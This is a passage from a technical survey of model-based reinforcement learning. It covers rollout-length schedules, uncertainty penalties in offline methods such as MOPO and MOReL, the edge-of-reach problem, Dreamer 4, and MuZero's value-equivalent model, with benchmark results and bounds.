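| Rollout length k | Result on Hopper |
|---|---|
| Rising from 1 to 15 during training | Best |
| 1 throughout | Kept much of the benefit |
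| 200 | Model still fairly accurate, but policy worse than with short rollouts |
| 500 | Model too inaccurate for effective learning |

One-step rollouts (k = 1) performed strongly even though they hardly move the agent away from the stored states, so most of their value must come from showing what the current policy's actions would do in those states. Longer rollouts add states that the current policy would reach, but on Hopper this helped only a little more. The best schedule rose to 25 steps on Ant and a simulated humanoid but stayed at 1 on three other tasks.

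Janner and colleagues tested for model exploitation by comparing a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment. The two were highly correlated. On other tasks the model was sometimes less accurate, but it tended to underestimate the true return, whereas exploitation would have produced overestimates. This is good evidence that the final policies did not depend on model errors, but weaker evidence that short rollouts were the reason, because the comparison did not include policies trained on long rollouts. MBPO also collects fresh data throughout training, which corrects some errors regardless of rollout length.

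### Letting the model's uncertainty set the length

A fixed schedule sets one rollout length for each stage of training, even though the model is more accurate in some states than in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) replaces the schedule with a test at every simulated step. Its method, MACURA, measures how much the ensemble members' predictions differ and ends the rollout once the disagreement passes a threshold. Rollouts can therefore run longer in states similar to the training data and stop early elsewhere.

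The threshold adapts during training. All rollouts begin in real states, so the disagreement at their first step shows how much is normal for states the agent has visited. MACURA takes the 95th percentile of these first-step values, averages it over all rounds so far and multiplies it by a scaling factor that the user sets. It also limits every rollout to 10 steps, since small errors can add up even when each step passes the test.

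On the standard tasks, MACURA learned faster than MBPO, most clearly on Ant and the humanoid, and it often ended up ahead of SAC. Part of the advantage came from better exploration. In the main comparison, MACURA added random noise to its actions in the real environment, while MBPO did not. Without this noise, MACURA did substantially worse on the humanoid.

Training on the humanoid became unstable when the scaling factor, which controls how far the model is trusted, was set too high or too low. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the instability at high values to model exploitation. They explain the instability at low values by arguing that a strict threshold admits only a narrow range of simulated data, and the critic overfits to it. Too much caution can therefore destabilize training even when the agent can keep collecting real data.

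Infoprop, a follow-up method introduced in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025), removes most of the need for the 10-step limit. It keeps a running total of the uncertainty along each rollout and stops when the uncertainty of a single step or the total is too high. It also reduces the extra scatter that comes from switching between ensemble members that disagree. On Hopper, the states in Infoprop rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed closer to the real data than MBPO's did after 11 steps.

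Infoprop matched or beat MACURA on several tasks but was unstable on the humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the main cause is probably an overfitted critic that has lost some of its ability to keep learning. If so, longer and more accurate rollouts are not enough, because the policy learner also has to train stably on the data they produce.

### Two horizons instead of one

The rollout length in MBPO controls both how far the agent gets from old states and how much simulated data it trains on. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses two kinds of rollout with separate lengths. The first runs for 20 steps from a real state and produces states that the current policy is likely to visit. The second starts from one of those states and runs for five steps, with the critic's estimate added at the end. The method updates the policy using the gradient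 of the second rollout's predicted return with respect to the policy's parameters.

The earlier half-cheetah experiment with Adam showed how quickly an optimiser of this kind can exploit a learned model. Kubo and colleagues keep the second rollout short for a different reason. Gradients become very unstable when they pass through many predictions. They tested second rollouts of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps, and five gave a good balance. For the first rollout, 20 steps did better than none.

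Because each update uses more information from the model, the method needs one update per real step, compared with 20 for MACURA on the humanoid. It learned at least as much as MACURA from the same amount of real data and ran about 17 times faster on average. Training on the humanoid for 500,000 real steps took 5.2 hours, compared with 104.3 for MACURA.

Kubo and colleagues also removed each kind of rollout in turn, and both reduced versions did worse across ten tasks. The version without the second rollout closely resembles MBPO, but it too made only one update per real step instead of MBPO's usual 20 to 40, so its results understate what MBPO can do. In a separate test, they retrained the critic from scratch and compared its values with returns from the real environment. Starting from simulated states instead of stored ones made those values clearly more accurate on three of five tasks.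 These 20-step rollouts were therefore useful despite their errors, but they did not check whether the policy was exploiting any of those errors.

### Failure on the DeepMind Control Suite

Most of the evidence for MBPO comes from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) also tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. They used one-step rollouts and the same settings throughout. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On six of the 15 Control Suite tasks, it never outperformed a random policy, although SAC learned all six.

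The gap had gone largely unnoticed for five years, perhaps partly because running the comparison took so long. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that comparing the two methods on those six tasks with the original code would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor, whereas their faster version took about four days.

Each rollout had only one step, so errors that compound within a rollout can't explain the failures. The models were inaccurate even on their own training data. Their typical error stayed above 25% of the size of the correct output on the failing tasks, and above 100% on the two hopper tasks, compared with well under 25% in Gym. None of the 174 combinations of settings tried across 441 training runs worked consistently.

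Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that every prediction was correct. MBPO could learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. They concluded that model error was only part of the problem.

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) identifies two faults in how MBPO trains its model. The first comes from a mismatch of scale. A single network predicts both the next state and the reward, and the training loss gives more weight to outputs with larger values. Control Suite rewards lie between 0 and 1, and on a task where a humanoid has to stand up, they had so little influence on training that the network predicted rewards near zero. Simulated transitions made up 95% of each training batch, so the critic learned to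 assign low values to everything the agent did.

The second fault is that the model predicts the change in state instead of the next state. This is standard practice and works well when states change smoothly. On the humanoid task, it made the networks much less certain of their predictions and the simulated transitions less reliable.

The repair rescales the reward and the next state separately and predicts the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven Control Suite tasks that the later paper counts as failures, and kept its performance in Gym. Neither change was enough alone. The result is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which even a perfect model did not reliably beat SAC, though the two sets of tasks only partly overlap. The two hopper tasks remain unsolved. Removing a touch sensor, whose readings jump abruptly, let the repaired method match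 SAC on only one of them.

The humanoid failure is almost the reverse of model exploitation. The model underestimated rewards, so there were no inflated scores for the optimiser to exploit. Underestimates can be harder to correct than overestimates, because an agent will try an action it overrates and record the disappointing result, but it has little reason to try one it underrates. On the quadruped tasks, simulated data made the critic's overestimates larger, which is closer to exploitation.

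Checking for uncertainty did not prevent the humanoid failure. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested MACURA and an older method, M2AC, which keeps the half of the simulated transitions with the least disagreement and lowers their rewards in proportion to their disagreement. Both methods performed no better than a random policy until they received the same repair to the model. The test used one-step rollouts and little tuning, so it doesn't show either method at its best. But every network in the ensemble was trained with the same badly scaled loss, so the networks could make similar predictions of the wrong rewards, and lowering those rewards further could not correct an underestimate.

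## MOPO and MOReL, which penalise uncertainty

An online agent that overestimates an action's value can discover the error by trying the action. An offline agent has to produce a finished policy from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's treatment records, without acting in the real environment, so it can't correct its estimates this way. If the policy exploits an error in the model, nobody finds out until the policy is in use.

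The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task as answering "what if" questions about behaviour that differs from what was recorded. Maximising expected return makes this harder because it moves the policy away from the situations in the data.

*COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an online method, uses ensemble disagreement in two ways. In simulated rollouts, it subtracts the disagreement from a plan's score to keep the policy away from doubtful predictions. In the real environment, it adds the disagreement to the score so that the agent visits promising states where the model is unsure and collects the missing data. An offline agent can use only the subtraction because it cannot collect new data.

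Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, fitted a model to a fixed dataset and trained policies in it without any safeguard against model exploitation. On three of four simulated robots, the true return could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. Their remedy, also called MOReL, appeared in the same month as another method, MOPO. Both penalise the agent for entering situations where the model is uncertain.

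### A penalty on disagreement

Suppose five models score a plan at 38, 8, 8, 8 and 8, giving a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 12. A second plan, which doesn't exploit model errors, has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1. A planner that compares means, as PETS does, picks the first plan. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each mean, the first plan scores 2 and the second scores 11, so it picks the second. Subtracting only a fifth of the standard deviation would also reverse the choice.

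Like averaging, the subtraction does not protect against an error that all five models share. It also rejects the first plan even if the optimistic model is right and the plan is worth 38.

### MOPO

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply the penalty to every simulated step. The policy trains on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of MOPO largely follows MBPO, with short rollouts from recorded states.

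The theory starts from an exact expression for the gap between predicted and true return. If a policy runs in the model for j steps and then in the real environment, moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a predicted one. This changes the return by the discounted difference between the true values of the two next states. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the gap.

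Nobody knows the true values, but a constant c times the distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state limits each difference. If u is at least as large as that distance everywhere, and λ = γc, then

true return ≥ predicted return − λ·E[u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …],

where uₜ is the value of u at step t of a rollout in the model. The right-hand side is the return under the penalised reward. MOPO therefore maximises a lower limit on the true return, and a policy can't score highly through model errors that u has fully counted.

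A second result compares MOPO's policy with any other policy π. The true return of MOPO's policy is at least π's true return minus 2λ times the discounted total of u along π's simulated rollouts. This total should be small for the policy that collected the data, so MOPO's policy should do about as well as that policy or better. The bound is weak for a policy that spends its time far from the data, even if that policy is excellent.

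The guarantee depends on u never understating the error, and the agent has no data to check this in unfamiliar situations. The theoretical penalty is also very large. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and r_max, and total variation as the distance, λ is 99·r_max. An estimated error of 0.01 would then subtract 0.99·r_max, which is almost the largest possible reward.

In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ and take u to be the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as ensemble disagreement, but the original formula uses the networks' predicted variance, which Chua and colleagues had seen collapse or explode away from the training data. When Yu and colleagues tried disagreement instead, it worked about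 as well on two standard datasets and somewhat worse on two harder tasks.

### MOReL

MOReL draws a sharp line between known and unknown situations. It measures the largest disagreement between any two models in an ensemble of four,

disc(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖,

where fᵢ(s, a) is model i's prediction of the next state. If the disagreement is below a threshold, the simulated step goes ahead with its normal reward. If it is above, the agent moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. With γ = 0.99, that costs 100κ from the moment of arrival.

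Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. MOReL, by contrast, leaves rewards inside the known region unchanged.

Its lower bound applies when rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and κ = R_max:

true return ≥ return with HALT − 2γR_max·α/(1−γ)² − 2R_max·d₀/(1−γ).

Here α is the model's largest total variation error on any step marked as known, and d₀ is the error in the learned distribution of starting states. The bound assumes that the detector marks a step as known only if the model's error is at most α, which a threshold on disagreement does not guarantee. Even with a perfect detector, the bound is loose. If γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the first penalty is 198·R_max, while any two returns can differ by at most 200·R_max.

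Kidambi and colleagues also bound how much MOReL can undervalue a good policy. On top of the errors already counted, the shortfall is at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair. With γ = 0.99, this extra shortfall can be as large as 73·R_max if the policy first reaches one after 100 steps, but only 1.3·R_max if it does so after 500. They prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid a loss of this kind, apart from a logarithmic factor.

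During training, the policy's return in MOReL's model with the HALT state stayed close to its true return and never greatly exceeded it. If the policy had been exploiting the model, its return there would have been well above its true return.

The absorbing state is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that ends the rollout with a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. A reward of zero deters the agent only where it could otherwise expect positive rewards.

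### Results on the D4RL benchmark

D4RL is a collection of offline datasets. The standard comparison uses three simulated robots (half-cheetah, hopper and walker) and four kinds of data. The random data come from an untrained policy and the medium data from a partly trained one. The mixed data are everything recorded while training an agent to the medium level, and the medium-expert data include episodes from a fully trained policy. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The averages below come from the results in the MOPO and MOReL papers. CQL is a model-free method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

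| Data | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 20 | 39 | 18 |
| Medium | 15 | 29 | 72 | 69 |
| Mixed | 40 | 53 | 61 | 42 |
| Medium-expert | 24 | 44 | 86 | 91 |
| All 12 datasets | 24 | 37 | 64 | 55 |

MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. The gap between MOPO and MOReL is weaker evidence about the two penalties, because the methods also train their policies differently. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists an average of 70 for MOPO in a comparison on newer versions of the datasets.

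Yu and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it. Two of their tasks reused old data for a new goal. In one, they took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and rewarded it for jumping. In the other, they took recordings of a four-legged ant running straight ahead and rewarded it for running at a 30-degree angle.

| Task | Return with penalty | Return without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed data | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,409 ± 429 |
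| Walker, mixed data | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,421 ± 359 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | 4,017 ± 144 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,531 ± 137 | 19 ± 49 |

The penalty made no difference to the average on the half-cheetah's original task, but it made a very large difference on the new goals, where the policy had to go beyond the recorded data. MOPO's jumping policy achieved more than twice the return of the best recorded episode. Methods without a penalty did not fail consistently, though. MBPO, which has no penalty, averaged 2,971 on the jumping task. MOPO could turn the ant by 45 degrees but not by 60 or 90.

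### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

A badly calibrated uncertainty estimate leaves some errors almost unpenalised and penalises some accurate predictions heavily. Yu and colleagues compensate by raising λ when u understates the error and lowering it when u overstates it. They also tried using the model's real prediction error as the penalty, which they could compute only because they had the simulator. This scored 3,819 on the jumping task, slightly less than the estimate did, so the estimate was good enough there.

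A single λ can't correct an uncertainty estimate that is too low in some places and too high in others. λ is also hard to choose. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* notes that researchers commonly tune such settings by running the finished policy in the real environment. A hospital that uses offline learning because it can't experiment on patients couldn't do this. Published scores therefore probably overstate how well these methods work without such tuning. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that high-variance estimates of the penalty also disrupt training.

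A strong penalty can also prevent good behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset contains it. In the original MOPO results on hopper's medium-expert data, imitating the recorded actions scored 112, MBPO 56 and MOPO 24. However, *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists 82 for MOPO and 54 for imitation on a newer version of this dataset, so the early failure was not inherent in the method.

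*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates the objection with a toy problem. An agent makes 100 pulls, choosing between two levers each time. The dataset covers only the first lever, which pays out half the time. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second lever, so an agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty never pulls it, even if it always pays out. An agent without a penalty can try the second lever a few times and then keep pulling whichever is better, risking a small loss for a possible large gain.

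The penalty may make sense in settings where even a few trial pulls could do harm. A policy that controls drug doses, for example, may not get a harmless trial, so the guaranteed half may be the right choice there.

### Failure with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues tested whether model errors were the whole problem by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. They used MOBILE, a successor to MOPO that penalises uncertainty in the critic's training targets. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero.

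| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Stopping rollouts early causes the problem. Suppose every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps, and some state is reachable on the fifth step but never sooner. That state appears in the training data only as the end of a transition. The critic uses its estimate of the state's value to train the values of earlier states, but nothing corrects the estimate itself. Sims and colleagues call such states "edge-of-reach". If the critic overrates one, the policy heads towards it and the inflated value spreads to earlier states.

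They confirmed the mechanism in a small world where a point moves around a plane. With the true dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, the policy ignored the rewards and aimed at an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values at these states, which were only 0.4% of those seen in training, fixed the problem completely.

On D4RL, estimated values without a penalty grew past 10 billion. The model could have caused this only by predicting rewards of around 100 million per step. For half-cheetah, it predicted an average reward of 4.89 per step, and the true figure was 5.01. This is strong evidence that the critic caused the growth and that it was not model exploitation as defined here.

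An online agent is less exposed to the problem. If it heads for an overrated state, it can reach that state in the real environment, and later rollouts can start there.

Sims and colleagues' method, RAVL, trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate. The critics tend to disagree at edge-of-reach states, so the minimum is low there. RAVL does not penalise model uncertainty, yet it worked with both the learned and the true dynamics.

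Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties had helped by accident, because model uncertainty also tends to be high far from the data. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the critics' disagreement was between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets, which supports only a partial overlap. The conclusion also fits MOPO better than MOReL. Sims and colleagues infer that MOReL would fail because its penalty vanishes too, but MOReL trains its policy differently and, as *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, is claimed not to need severely shortened rollouts.

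Learned models are very accurate on the main D4RL tasks, and Sims and colleagues expect model errors to matter more elsewhere. In their tests with camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside the multiple critics because it improved the results. The edge-of-reach problem may also have contributed to the collapses that Yu and colleagues saw without a penalty, since their test did not separate its effects from those of model error.

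### Long rollouts without a penalty

If the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout is unreliable, longer rollouts reduce its influence, because the estimate is multiplied by γᴴ after H simulated steps. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 adds about 95 to the starting value after 5 steps but only about 8 after 256.

NEUBAY, the method in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, uses this. It treats its 100 models as guesses about the real environment, which together approximate a Bayesian probability distribution. Each rollout uses one model throughout, and the policy is trained to maximise the average return over all the models. The policy also has a memory, so it can infer from experience which model fits the environment it is in.

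Rollouts of this length would normally diverge. NEUBAY rescales the activations inside each network, which limits how far a single prediction can move the state. In one half-cheetah test without this rescaling, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps.

NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to end rollouts, stopping when disagreement exceeds its maximum over the dataset. MOReL also stops at a threshold, but it then assigns a very low reward for every step after that, whereas NEUBAY uses its critic to estimate the rewards that would have followed. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of the dataset's disagreement cut the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5, because shorter rollouts brought back the inflated value estimates.

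The best penalised method averaged 83.6 on the same 12 datasets, so dropping the penalty lowered scores only slightly there. The gap was much wider on mazes with rare rewards, at 28.8 to 64.9. NEUBAY did best with poor or varied data and worst with narrow data. No single penalty strength suited every task. Adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score on hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties significantly lowered its scores on six of eight low-quality datasets.

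### Dreamer 4 and recorded behaviour

Dreamer 4 restrains the policy directly instead of estimating the model's uncertainty. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. The agent first learns to predict the video and imitate the players' actions. It then improves its policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model, with a frozen copy of the imitating policy as the reference that restrains it.

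The training loss includes the term

β · Σ π(a|s) · ln[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the frozen copy, the sum runs over actions and β = 0.3. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. A policy that always takes an action to which the copy gives a 50% chance pays 0.2. If the copy gives that action a chance of one in a thousand, the policy pays 2.1. A trick that no human player would try therefore has to overcome a much larger penalty.

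Two other choices may reduce exploitation. The policy update depends only on whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, so a greatly inflated prediction has no more effect than a slightly inflated one. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to balance tasks with different reward scales. They also trained the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, not on the sample selected for success, to avoid making the model too optimistic.

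Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to obtain them, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent that imitated players using a large pretrained vision-language model. Training in the world model also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitating policy, with larger gains on harder milestones. The policy evidently learned something true from simulated experience, although these comparisons do not isolate the frozen copy's contribution.

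Yu and colleagues had argued against tying a policy to recorded behaviour because this limits how far the policy can improve on the data. Dreamer 4 is partly subject to that limit. It also constrains the policy's actions but not the model's predictions. When people played inside the world model, they could complete 14 of 16 tasks, but inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. A policy could benefit from such an error while taking only actions that human players often take.

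## MuZero's model, trained to predict value

PETS, MBPO, MOPO and MOReL all train a model to predict the next state and then try to limit the damage from its errors. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), changes the training target so that its model predicts only the rewards, values and promising actions that a planner uses. MuZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches with the true rules of the game, while MuZero learns a substitute for them, which also allows it to play Atari video games.

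### Three functions in place of the rules

MuZero has three neural networks, which it trains together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state, s₀. In Go, it receives the last eight board positions. In Atari, it receives the last 32 frames and actions.
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
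- The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs action probabilities and a value: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ). The action probabilities are the policy prior, a guess at which actions are good.

MuZero looks three moves ahead by applying the representation function h once and the dynamics function g three times. It never reconstructs a board or a screen, and a latent state does not have to correspond to a real position. The dynamics function is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always lead to the same prediction.

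AlphaZero's search uses the rules for three jobs, which MuZero handles differently:

| Job | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the position after a move | Applies the rules | Predicts the next latent state |
| Excluding illegal moves | Everywhere in the search | Only at the current position |
| Handling the end of the game | Stops and uses the true result | Can search on, using predicted values |

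MuZero can check which moves are legal in the real game only at the current position. Further ahead, it relies on the network to give illegal moves very low probabilities, which the network soon learns to do because those moves never occur in its recorded games. For the same reason, the model is never trained on what follows an illegal move, so its prediction for one could be anything, and only the low probability keeps such a move out of the plan.

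MuZero treats a finished game as an absorbing state during training. The network learns to keep predicting the same value whatever actions follow, so the search can continue past the end of the game without harm.

### How the search works

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible action sequences from the current state. Each node is a latent state and each branch is an action. One pass through the tree, called a simulation, has three stages:

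1. Selection: starting from the current state, follow the action with the highest score at each node until reaching an action that the search has not yet tried there.
2. Expansion: use g to predict the reward and latent state that follow this action, and f to predict the new state's value and action probabilities. Add the new state to the tree.
3. Backup: for each action on the path, add up the discounted rewards predicted after it and the new state's discounted value. Include this total in the action's running average, Q.

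MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari. The selection score, known as pUCT, is

Q(s, a) + c(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P(s, a) is the policy prior, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a in state s, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1. The factor c(s) is 1.25 + ln[(N(s) + 19,653)/19,652], which stays between 1.25 and 1.29 for up to 800 visits. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. As an action collects visits, its bonus shrinks and its average result matters more.

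The prior strongly limits which actions the search tries. Suppose one action has a prior of 90%, an average result of 0.6 and all the visits so far. An untried action starts with Q = 0, so the search tries it only if its exploration bonus alone exceeds the first action's score. This takes a prior of about 8.5% after 50 visits, or about 1.8% after 800. The search never tries actions with lower priors, however high their predicted values would have been. CEM has no such filter, and ranks every sequence it samples by predicted return. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that the prior also steers MuZero's search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

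Averaging during backup gives some protection against isolated errors. Suppose the search has evaluated 99 positions after a move, with an average value of 0.4, and the next evaluation is a mistaken 1.0. The average rises only to 0.406, whereas backing up the maximum would raise the move's value to 1.0. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, makes this argument against the minimax search of traditional chess programs. Minimax assumes best play by both sides, so it can carry the largest error in the tree up to the current position.

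Averaging over simulations gives less protection against model errors if the model overrates a whole group of related positions. High values attract more simulations, which then find more high values. With unlimited simulations, MCTS converges to the best plan according to the model, so averaging no longer helps if the model is wrong.

### How search results become training targets

After the last simulation, MuZero turns the visit counts at the current state into a search policy, π. If 600 of 800 simulations began with the same move, that move gets a probability of 75%. MuZero draws its real action from these probabilities. It stores the search policy, the average value found by the search (ν) and the reward it receives after acting.

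For training, MuZero picks a recorded moment t and the five actions that really followed it. It encodes the observations at t with h, then applies g five times using those actions. This gives predictions for the starting point and for each of the next five steps, which MuZero compares with three targets:

- The policy target, π, is the search policy from that moment in the recorded game.
- The value target, z, is the final result of the game in chess, shogi and Go. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus γ¹⁰ times the search value ν ten steps later.
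- The reward target, u, is the reward that MuZero really received.

The supplement to the 2020 journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, gives the loss as

Σₖ₌₀…₅ [ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ)] + Σₖ₌₁…₅ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + c‖θ‖².

The functions ℓᵖ, ℓᵛ and ℓʳ measure errors in the policy, value and reward. The policy error is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to an action that the search favoured. The value error is squared error in board games and a form of cross-entropy in Atari. Board games have no rewards before the end, so the reward term is zero. The final term penalises large network parameters, θ.

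MuZero's dynamics function learns only through its effect on later predictions of reward, value and policy, because no term in the loss compares its predicted latent states with a target. During training, each latent state it predicts is the input to its next step, so it learns to predict from its own outputs. PETS and MBPO train their models on single steps from real states, so those models are not trained on inputs that contain their own prediction errors.

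MuZero improves in a loop. The search usually finds a better policy than the prior, training moves the prior towards the search policy, and the next search starts from a better prior. As with other online agents, playing in the real environment corrects some overestimates.

The correction is less direct in Atari than in board games, where the value target is the real result. In Atari, the target includes the search value from ten steps later. The discount factor is 0.997, so this value has a weight of 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.97. If the search overestimates it by 100, the target is 97 too high.

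### Value equivalence

A model can be useful for planning even if it ignores much of the environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out exactly what such a model has to get right. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a policy π, the value update is

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)],

where E averages over the policy's actions and the next states s′. Using the learned model's rewards and transitions instead gives another update, T̃_π v. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

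T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Replacing the environment with the model then changes none of these updates. Fewer models meet this condition as the sets of policies and functions grow, and only a perfect model meets it for all policies and all functions.

A small set of policies and functions can leave much of the model undetermined. Suppose an environment has ten states and two actions, and the rewards are known. A model of its transitions has 180 free numbers, nine for each of the 20 combinations of state and action. Even with every possible function v, a single deterministic policy fixes only 90 of them. The other 90 describe actions that the policy never takes, and they could have any values.

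This freedom can help because a small network does not have to use capacity on irrelevant details. Grimm and colleagues found that, on three simple tasks, value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the requirement. The model only has to give every policy in Π its true value function:

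ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π.

A model can give policies their correct values even when its dynamics are badly wrong. One model of a small grid world included diagonal moves that the real environment does not allow, yet it gave every policy the correct value.

If Π contains every deterministic policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The guarantee fails if even one policy is missing, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may give it the wrong value.

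MuZero's loss covers far fewer policies. Grimm and colleagues prove that

C · (average MuZero loss) ≥ (proper value-equivalence error for π)²,

where π is the policy that collected the data and C is a constant. The error compares two values for each state: the true value under π, and the value from a five-step rollout in the model with the true value function applied at the end. It gives more weight to states that π visits often.

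The proof combines two parts of the loss. The value error before the first simulated step limits how far the learned value function can be from the true one. The reward errors and the value error after five steps limit how much further error the model adds. The proof simplifies MuZero by using squared errors throughout and treating the search value as the network's own estimate. It also assumes that value errors are not concentrated in rarely visited states.

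With the Atari settings, C is at least 4,700, so the inequality is too loose to guarantee accurate values in practice, but it does explain the purpose of the loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also identifies proper value equivalence as the closest match to MuZero's objective.

MuZero's training covers slightly more than a single policy, because its stored games come from many earlier versions of the agent. Grimm and colleagues tried to widen this coverage by adding a loss based on the value functions of past policies to a version of MuZero without stored games. This slightly improved performance across 57 Atari games. However, the agent had used all of these policies in real play, so actions that no version of it had taken remained uncovered.

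### Two states that the model may merge

A model can satisfy proper value equivalence and still mislead a planner. In a small example, an agent starts in state A or state B and can walk or jump, and either action ends the episode. The agent has always walked.

| Action | True reward in A | True reward in B | Model's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jump | 10 | −10 | Anything, such as 5 |

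A and B have the same value under the policy that always walks, so the model may map them to the same latent state. The model's reward, value and policy predictions are then correct for every recorded step, and it is proper value equivalent for the only policy in the data. No recorded step involves a jump, so the loss does not affect the prediction of 5.

A planner that uses this model will jump. In B, this is model exploitation, because the predicted return is 5 and the true return is −10. No single prediction could be right for both states. If the model had predicted −5, the planner would keep walking and miss the reward of 10 in A.

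Value equivalence therefore gives no protection outside the policies it covers. In this example, MuZero's prior protects it. The agent has never jumped, so training pushes the prior for jumping towards zero, and the search is unlikely to try it. If the agent did jump in both states, the loss would force the model to separate them, because one latent state can't predict both 10 and −10.

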